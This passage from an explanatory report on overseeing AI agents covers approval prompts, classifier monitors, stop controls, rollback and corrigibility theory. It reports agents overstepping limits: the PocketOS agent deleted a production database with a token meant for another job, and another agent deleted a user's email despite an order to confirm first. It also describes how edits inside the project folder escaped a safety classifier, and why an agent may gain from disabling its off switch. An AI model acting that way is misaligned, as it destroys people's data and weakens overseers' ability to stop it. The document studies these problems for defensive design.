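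The clerk also needs separate options for rejecting one payment and for telling the agent not to pay this supplier at all. An agent that cannot distinguish between the two may submit the same payment again in another form.

The agent's explanation comes from the same information and reasoning as the action, so it is not independent evidence. If a forged email led the agent to accept new bank details, its explanation will present those details as genuine. The software should therefore take the facts in the prompt from the bank and the order system, not from the agent's explanation.

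Even an accurate display may fail if a persuasive explanation appears beside it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a trusted display with a simulated approver that relied on the agent's explanation whenever there was one. The display gave this approver no protection unless the design removed or withheld the explanation. This is a worst case, since real people vary in how much they rely on explanations. An explanation can still help a person understand an unfamiliar action, so the prompt could show it only after they have looked at the facts, as suggested for code review.

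### What users do when they have the choice

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that experienced users used full automatic approval in about twice the share of sessions that new users did. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, which are continuous stretches of the agent's work, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

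Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving steps in advance (a human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (a human on the loop). The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work and may not notice a dangerous command, which makes the change less reassuring.

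The agent also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. Developers can train a model to ask when it is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The study covered only one company's product and relied on Claude itself to classify the reasons for stopping. Experienced users may have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start, or may take on harder tasks. Claude Code's default has also changed since then. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 ordinary interactive sessions on every plan started in "auto mode", in which a model reviews actions instead of the person.

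In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code cannot make up for careless approvals, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

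Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, come from a sample that does not represent all developers, and cannot show causation. But they give little support to the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

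### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch dangerous actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

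The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop examining prompts after seeing many of them, although people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem and shorter sessions would not have solved it.

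Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own at risk, which might have made them less careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would catch them all.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they seem to. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts are for safe commands. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Stronger evidence is that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per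 cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain some of this gap.

The testers did far worse than the people in Yan's study, who blocked 60 per cent of the overreach when asked to approve every action. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of them should have been refused. People may do better when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

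The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the company's article. He accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

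### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run without a check.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
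3. Other actions, including most commands, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product asks a person what to do.

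The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But the tool results can contain information the classifier needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a list of jobs, the classifier cannot check who owns the job the agent picked.

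This version blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

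### Why another test found far more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on cases where consent is hard to judge. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or extent often was not. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similar-looking jobs had to stay untouched. A fixed set of rules determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81 per cent) and blocked 20 per cent of the safe ones.

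Part of the difference from Anthropic's 11 per cent comes from actions the classifier never examined. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. The file was inside the project folder, so the edit ran without a check. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. An STPA diagram with an arrow for each way the agent can change the system could have revealed this path.

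The classifier still missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, or 70 per cent. These were hard cases because Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A command to delete a named item looks much the same whoever owns the item, and the classifier did not receive the tool results that listed the owners. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, the danger was clear from the commands themselves.

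The two tests also used different versions of the classifier. By August, Anthropic had given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. That might help with some of the ambiguous cases, but it does not show which job the user meant.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their figure with the 17 per cent that Anthropic measured on real cases, because the workloads are so different. They used invented tasks and a single agent model, and another model judged whether each action was safe. A human annotator agreed with the judging model in 44 of 50 cases. They did not test human approvers, so the 81 per cent does not show that people would have done better.

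A classifier's overall miss rate in a workplace depends heavily on the mix of cases there. Suppose it misses 11 per cent of the obvious dangers and 81 per cent of the ambiguous ones. It will miss 18 per cent overall if one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, and 46 per cent if half are. An organisation has to test such a classifier on its own kind of work to know how much protection it would provide.

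### What a person adds to a classifier

Using both a person and a classifier seems safer than relying on either alone, and Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
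| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of 1,000 such commands, people alone would let through about 864 and the classifier alone about 110. If either could block a command and their errors were independent, about 95 would get past both (0.864 × 0.110 × 1,000). In the experiment, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both, or about 104 per 1,000.

Testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, probably because some commands look routine to any reviewer who reads the same text. Adding a person to the classifier therefore reduced the number of commands that got through only from 110 to 104 per 1,000, and someone had to answer every prompt.

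In real use, the two checks would also affect each other. A person who sees fewer prompts may read them more carefully, but may also pay less attention if they know a classifier has already checked the action, as people often do with automated aids.

It also matters whether people can overrule the classifier's blocks. If they can, and they treat its warnings like any other prompt, the 800 commands that testers approved would run along with the 116 that the classifier missed. That is a rate of 870 per 1,000, slightly worse than people alone. People would probably take a specific warning more seriously than a routine prompt, but the second group in Yan's study still approved nearly half of the overreach that the model had flagged. Some blocks should therefore be impossible to approve with a click. In auto mode, for example, a user can't click to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders,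 and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Where approval is worth its cost

In the earlier example of routine payments, a check cost £1.50 in staff time and an unchecked payment carried an expected loss of £5. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the check saves 68p, which is less than it costs. At the 60 per cent in Yan's study, it saves £3, twice its cost. If a classifier has already stopped 89 per cent of the bad payments, the expected loss falls to 55p, and a person who catches 5 per cent of the rest saves less than 3p. Payments are not coding commands, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a second check on everything comes to cost more than it saves.

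Approval makes most sense for irreversible actions that could do severe harm, provided there are few of them. Anthropic's usage study found that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions on its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the office agent's 2,000 daily actions would produce 16 prompts, few enough for someone to review carefully, and at three minutes each they would take 48 minutes. Even in its article promoting auto mode, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

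Asking a person also helps when only they know the answer. A user who wants to cancel a job knows which job is theirs, but a classifier can't determine this from the request and the command alone. The system should then ask which of three listed jobs to cancel, because the user can't answer that by clicking "allow" out of habit. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

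People scrutinise plans more than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach, so they do not measure how often people catch something dangerous. They do suggest that people read plans, and changing direction at that stage takes very little work. Approval is only useful if the agent keeps to the plan, so the software should ask again when an action falls outside it. For routine, reversible actions, it is usually less work to let the agent proceed and make sure the actions can be undone than to ask first.

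## Building ways to pause, undo and shut down

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful action, and people approve most of what they see. Designers therefore also need ways to change what an agent is doing after it has started. These interventions range from editing one line of a draft to taking a model away from all its users, and each depends on a mechanism built in advance.

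### From a correction to a recall

The table lists seven interventions, roughly from mildest to strongest, as they might apply to the office agent.

| Intervention | Example | What must exist beforehand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A clerk fixes a price in a draft quote | Drafts that people can edit, and a record of each change | The quote has gone out, or the agent repeats the mistake |
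| Redirect | A manager tells the agent to leave refunds and work on invoices | A channel the agent checks during a task | The agent sees the message late or ignores it |
| Pause | A clerk holds all payments while calling a supplier | A switch outside the model, and saved progress | A deadline passes, or processes the agent started keep running |
| Restrict permissions | The IT team removes the agent's access to the bank | Separate credentials for each agent, which staff can cancel at once | The agent has another credential that does the same job |
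| Roll back | The IT team restores yesterday's supplier list | Earlier versions, separate backups and a log of actions | The effects have left the system, as with money or emails |
| Shut down | The IT team ends every process the agent is running | A list of those processes, and staff who can take over the work | A scheduled job survives, or the stop leaves a change half finished |
| Withdraw the model | The developer removes the model for all customers | Control over access, and a substitute that customers have tested | People hold copies of the model, or cannot work without it |

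A milder measure is often better if it ends the harm, because people hesitate to use a very disruptive one. For example, removing an agent's access to the bank stops it from making wrong payments but lets it carry on summarising files.

A chat message is not a reliable way to redirect or pause an agent. Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose agent deleted her email after she had told it to confirm first, tried to stop it from her phone. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she had to run to her computer instead. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). A stop control should act on the software that carries out the model's commands, and the overseer should be able to use the control from anywhere. It must also work without the model's cooperation,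 particularly if the model has an incentive to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the suspension began that day. The suspension affected every customer, including Americans, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on that scale, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Bove (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that the company had restored global access to Fable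 5.

The order was not about emergent behaviour, but it shows that a provider can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, and that it can't limit the withdrawal to one group of users unless it can identify that group. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A provider able to disable one feature or one group of accounts could act on weaker evidence, because a mistake would do less harm.

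Regulators may also learn of a problem too late to use such powers well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to intervene in what agents do. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

### Intervenability

Many problems call for a brief exception, after which the system can go back to normal. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as an unplanned, temporary change that a person makes to an automated process. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes emergency stops and permanent changes. A system has intervenability if its interface lets people observe the process, intervene in it and end the intervention.

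Herrmann uses automatic braking in trucks to show how an intervention button differs from an emergency stop. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time, after which it would resume and notify the driver.

Suppose someone turns a knob on an office coffee machine to get more water. This is an intervention if it affects only that cup, and a reconfiguration if it also changes every later one. The distinction matters most when several people share a system, because each expects to find it in its normal state.

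Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand:

1. Interrupt the process or reject a decision, then let the system resume. A driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed.
2. Take over for a while, or change one decision. A driver steers through a construction site.
3. Change data, limits or rules for the present case. A passenger lowers the car's speed on a scenic road.
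4. Make such a change as an experiment. An engineer raises an alarm's threshold to see whether the alarm was justified.
5. Change how the system will handle a future period or type of case. A warehouse delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties.
6. Change several linked processes while allowing for side effects. A household postpones several energy-hungry tasks until its solar panels are producing again.

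Automatic resumption suits the truck because the braking system is normally safer on than off. But resuming an agent that has started to misbehave would restore the danger. A pause on an agent should therefore last until a person ends it, unless the reason for the pause was clearly temporary.

Repeated interventions can show staff where the design needs changing. Herrmann suggests that if truck drivers suspend the braking at every motorway entrance, the system should be changed to do this itself and give a clear warning. The system has to record each intervention, and preferably the reason for it, so that staff can find the pattern. It may propose a permanent change, but people should decide whether to make it. Clerks who keep correcting the same tax code on one supplier's invoices, for example, have found a rule that needs changing. A low number of interventions is harder to interpret, because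 employees may not dare to overrule the system. Herrmann argues that managers have to encourage interventions and support the people who make them.

No experiment has yet shown that intervenability reduces harm. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and knows of no complete intervention interface that researchers could test. Laboratory tests are also difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which are hard to anticipate or reproduce.

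### The timing condition

An intervention prevents a harm only if it takes effect first. Writing *t* for the length of each stage, the condition is:

*t*<sub>detection</sub> + *t*<sub>decision</sub> + *t*<sub>effect</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

Detection time and the time to harm both start when the agent goes wrong. Decision time starts at the alarm, and effect time starts once the overseer has decided. The late stop command in a hazard analysis is a case where detection, decision and effect together take longer than the time to harm.

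If an agent takes 160 actions an hour and a monitor raises the alarm 30 minutes after it goes wrong, the agent takes 80 actions before anyone is alerted. If the person who responds has another 30 minutes to act, the agent can take up to 80 more, even if the stop works instantly. This arrangement can prevent a wrong payment that the bank will send in the evening, but not a wrong email that goes out at once.

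If each of those 160 actions has a 1 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>160</sup>, or 80 per cent. Cutting the total response time to five minutes would reduce the number of actions to about 13 and the chance of harm to 12 per cent. If an action cannot run until a check has passed, stopping it does not depend on response time.

Real delays can be longer because some monitors review a session only after it ends. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents does so within 30 minutes, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If an agent working at the same pace goes wrong one hour into a four-hour session, it takes another 480 actions before the review can begin. The review is then too late to stop the agent and can only help people repair the damage.

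In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, so a faster stop button would barely have shortened it. That month an autonomous AI agent system also broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

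Some harms happen too fast for even someone watching the screen to stop them. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a user's report that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who took 15 seconds to notice and press stop would lose more than 6,000 files.

### Stopping in a safe state

When people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, the system has to make itself safe, and designers need good evidence before release that it will. John McDermid, a safety engineer, describes two ways to do this in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019).

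An automatic off switch is enough when stopping causes no unacceptable harm. Computerised stock markets suspend trading in a share if its value leaves a set range. The halt takes effect without anyone having to work out why the price moved, so this kind of limit can also contain behaviour that nobody foresaw. The office agent could have a similar switch that freezes its payments after 20 in an hour. The switch would miss a single fraudulent payment and would sometimes freeze legitimate ones at a busy time of the month.

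Before a self-driving car in the fast lane can switch off, it has to keep driving until it reaches a minimum-risk state, such as being stopped at the side of the road. This may take a few tens of seconds. A ship may have to operate for several more days to reach port, or stay where it is until a rescue crew arrives. McDermid considers this the hardest kind of control to justify, because engineers must show that the system can keep operating safely while parts of it, possibly including the AI, are failing.

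Software agents also have tasks that are dangerous to abandon halfway. For example, if somebody kills an agent after it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one, some customers may get two bills and others none. In a minimum-risk state, the current account would be complete in one system, neither system would send bills, and staff would have a list of the accounts already moved. Programmers can make this state easier to reach by dividing the work into small units that either finish completely or change nothing.

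However, an agent that is causing the harm should not control its own shutdown, so the surrounding software should complete or reverse the current unit of work and then block further actions. Completing or reversing work takes time, so overseers also need an immediate stop for cases in which every further second adds damage. If an agent is wrongly deleting an archive, for example, stopping halfway is better than letting it finish. Somebody has to decide in advance which control to use for each kind of alarm, since an overseer in a hurry may not be able to work it out.

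### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the service when it hit a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command, though PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Railway's system ran the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

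Crane says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless someone requested them. When asked afterwards why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its actions. The command and the token are better established, since Railway's account confirms both.

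The two companies disagree about the backups. Crane reported that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version, which is that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on 27 April. The backups did exist, but more than 30 hours after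 the deletion, nobody had been able to tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS's token covered the whole account but that Railway also offered narrower ones, including tokens for one project or one environment, though it had not made the choice obvious. Even these might not have been narrow enough, because a token for managing the live service's domains needs access to the live project and so might still have been able to delete the database. A token that could change only domains could not have been used to delete it.

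Several design choices could have changed the outcome:

| Design choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A stop button | None, since one command did all the damage in nine seconds |
| Typing the volume's name to confirm | Little, since an agent can type a name |
| Confirmation on a person's phone | It prevents the deletion if the person reads the request and refuses |
| A token limited to domains | It prevents the deletion unless the agent finds a stronger token |
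| A 48-hour delay before deletion | The deletion starts, and Crane cancels it |
| A daily backup with another provider | PocketOS loses up to a day of bookings and can restore the rest itself |

The delay would have limited the loss most reliably, because it does not require anyone to foresee that an agent will find a token or to make a good decision under pressure. Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost all of the 48 hours left.

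Railway already had this delay on its dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, but not on the programming interface that the agent used, even though software can act much faster than a person clicking through menus. Railway has since extended the delay to every deletion and now also delays deleting the backups.

### What rollback can restore

Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier state, and it works best on data that the organisation controls. It requires a copy from before the mistake, a way to identify it, and enough storage to keep copies until somebody notices the mistake. If a firm keeps daily backups for a week and discovers after ten days that an agent has been corrupting its records, every backup contains the damage.

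A backup also needs protection from whatever threatens the original. Crane objects to calling something a backup if deleting the data deletes it too. A different account should control the backup, because storing it elsewhere isn't enough if the agent's credentials can delete it there too.

Restoring everything also removes legitimate work. If a firm makes a backup every midnight and a fault occurs at a random time, a full restoration loses 12 hours of work on average. A log of the agent's actions lets staff reverse only the harmful ones, but the log may be very long. After its break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It used AI models to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model running on its own computers. It advises others to choose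 and check such a model before they need it.

Rollback usually can't undo effects outside the organisation's own systems. Restoring an email server to yesterday's state does not remove a message from the recipient's inbox. The organisation can send a correction or ask for a payment to be returned, but these are new actions that depend on other people and may only partly repair the harm.

### When an action outruns the switch

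Kill switches and rollback added to an otherwise unchanged system can fail against three kinds of action. Fast actions finish before anyone responds, irreversible ones leave nothing to restore, and widely distributed ones continue in places the switch does not reach. The PocketOS deletion was fast, and for a weekend it seemed irreversible. Besides adding a switch, designers can change the actions themselves.

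Delays make some irreversible actions reversible by giving people time to cancel them before they cause harm. The delay must be longer than the longest period when nobody is monitoring the agent. Under a 48-hour delay, for example, a deletion made at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return from the weekend. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or purge deleted files early. Delays suit deletions and large payments, but not urgent actions such as locking a compromised account.

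Staged execution limits how much an agent can do before someone sees the result. If software limited an agent to 100 deletions a minute, deleting 48,000 files would take eight hours. A person who stopped the agent after 15 minutes would lose 1,500 files, about 3 per cent. Railway also lets its users collect changes to a project and review them together before any take effect. This review depends on the reviewer noticing the bad change, whereas a speed limit works even if the person approved the task by mistake.

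Narrow permissions are the main defence against actions that spread. An agent that can reach only one project can't directly damage others, however quickly it works. Credentials that expire also end access without anyone having to intervene. If the agent taking 160 actions an hour has a one-hour token, it loses that access after about 160 actions unless something renews it. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and users choose which projects each tool can reach. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and the PocketOS agent bypassed the routes Railway had designed for agents. Abdelwahab's claim that the newer connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

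These measures don't help once confidential data has reached a stranger or a machine has injured someone. Slowing the agent down or dividing its work may reduce how often this happens, but it cannot reverse harm that has already occurred. Actions that risk such harm need safeguards before the agent takes them, either by withholding permission or by having a person review each case.

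## Designing systems that accept interruption

A stop control should work without the agent's cooperation, but it is more dependable if the agent has no reason to work against it. An agent that can run code and send messages might otherwise disable the control, start a copy the control does not reach, or persuade people to leave it running. Most of the theory on this problem is older than today's AI agents. It describes two ways resistance could arise without anyone designing it. An agent that plans may work out that being stopped would keep it from its goal, and an agent that learns from rewards may come to avoid situations in which people stop it.

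### Why a goal gives a reason to keep running

Suppose a robot scores 1 point if it delivers a coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it would prefer to disable the switch even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the same argument about almost any goal that a numerical score can express, since an agent can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run.

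They also explain why penalties are a poor remedy. If the designers deduct half a point for disabling the switch, the robot will leave it alone. But it still gains a tenth of a point from avoiding a stop in any other way, such as taking a route where nobody can reach it. The designers would have to think of all these ways in advance. Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to look for them. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, including when they change its goals or shut it down. Nayebi (2026) describes this as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value. People who disagree about what an AI system should do may still agree that they should be able to correct it.

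### A robot that people stop in the rain

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and because the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task, it learns to stay indoors even though its owners still want the outside boxes. In other circumstances, an agent might learn to disable its stop button because that earns more reward.

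Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, an imposed policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "stand still", replaces the agent's own. If *I* is the probability that a situation calls for an interruption and *θ* the probability that the interruption then takes effect, the agent follows the imposed policy with probability *θI* and its own policy otherwise.

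The agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not permanently distort what it learns. More exactly, for any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed policy, it must be possible to raise *θ* towards 1 while the agent's own policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The robot should eventually choose its actions as if it would never be stopped again, however often people have stopped it before.

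Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward *r* to an estimate *Q* of what the next situation *s′* is worth, reduced by a discount factor *γ* because later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning uses the best available next action: *r* + *γ* max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*).
- Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes: *r* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*).

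Suppose each trip outside is a separate task with no discounting. Once outdoors, the robot either carries a box, which is worth 1, or a person shuts it down, which is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values going outside at 1. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns, which happen half the time, so it values going outside at 0.5. Sorting indoors earns 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. After an interruption, it updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one imposed on it.

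The probability that an interruption takes effect, *θ*, also has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning and reach 1 only in the limit. If people stopped the robot on every trip from the first day, it would never carry a box or learn what doing so was worth. The proof holds, for example, if *θ* = 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation. After 100 visits, 90 per cent of stop commands would take effect, and after 10,000 visits, 99 per cent. A different constant would make more of the early commands work, but the agent would explore more slowly.

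An emergency stop has to work every time, but the proof does not cover an agent that is still learning under such a stop. Designers can avoid this conflict by letting the agent finish learning, for example in a simulator, before they apply interruptions. This does not help with an agent that keeps learning on the job. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for particular learning algorithms and only in the limit, so it is not a general property of deployed agents.

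An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted also won't prepare for scheduled interruptions. If the office agent shuts down at two every morning, it should finish or save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a learned reason to avoid interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a positive reason to allow them. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

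- It can act without asking, which is worth E[*U*], the average value of the action.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

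E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves the off switch alone and waits, the person blocks the action when it would be bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting.

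The robot gains from leaving itself open to being switched off because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the action was bad. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would give it no information about *U*, and it would have no reason to allow it.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

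0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This exceeds the 2 from acting alone only if *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err less when more is at stake, and also find that the robot's incentive to wait grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

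Careless approval can therefore weaken the argument for deferring to a person. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the person in the game approved the same share of bad actions but never refused a good one, waiting would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10, or about 2.5, slightly more than acting. If the person also refused one good action in ten, waiting would be worth about 1.9, and the robot would do better to act without waiting.

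### When deferring stops paying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes act without letting a person switch it off. Their example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. Giving the toddler an off switch would be reckless, because the car can identify the right action and the toddler is a poor judge of it. But by the same logic, a car that wrongly classified an adult passenger as incompetent would deny them an off switch too.

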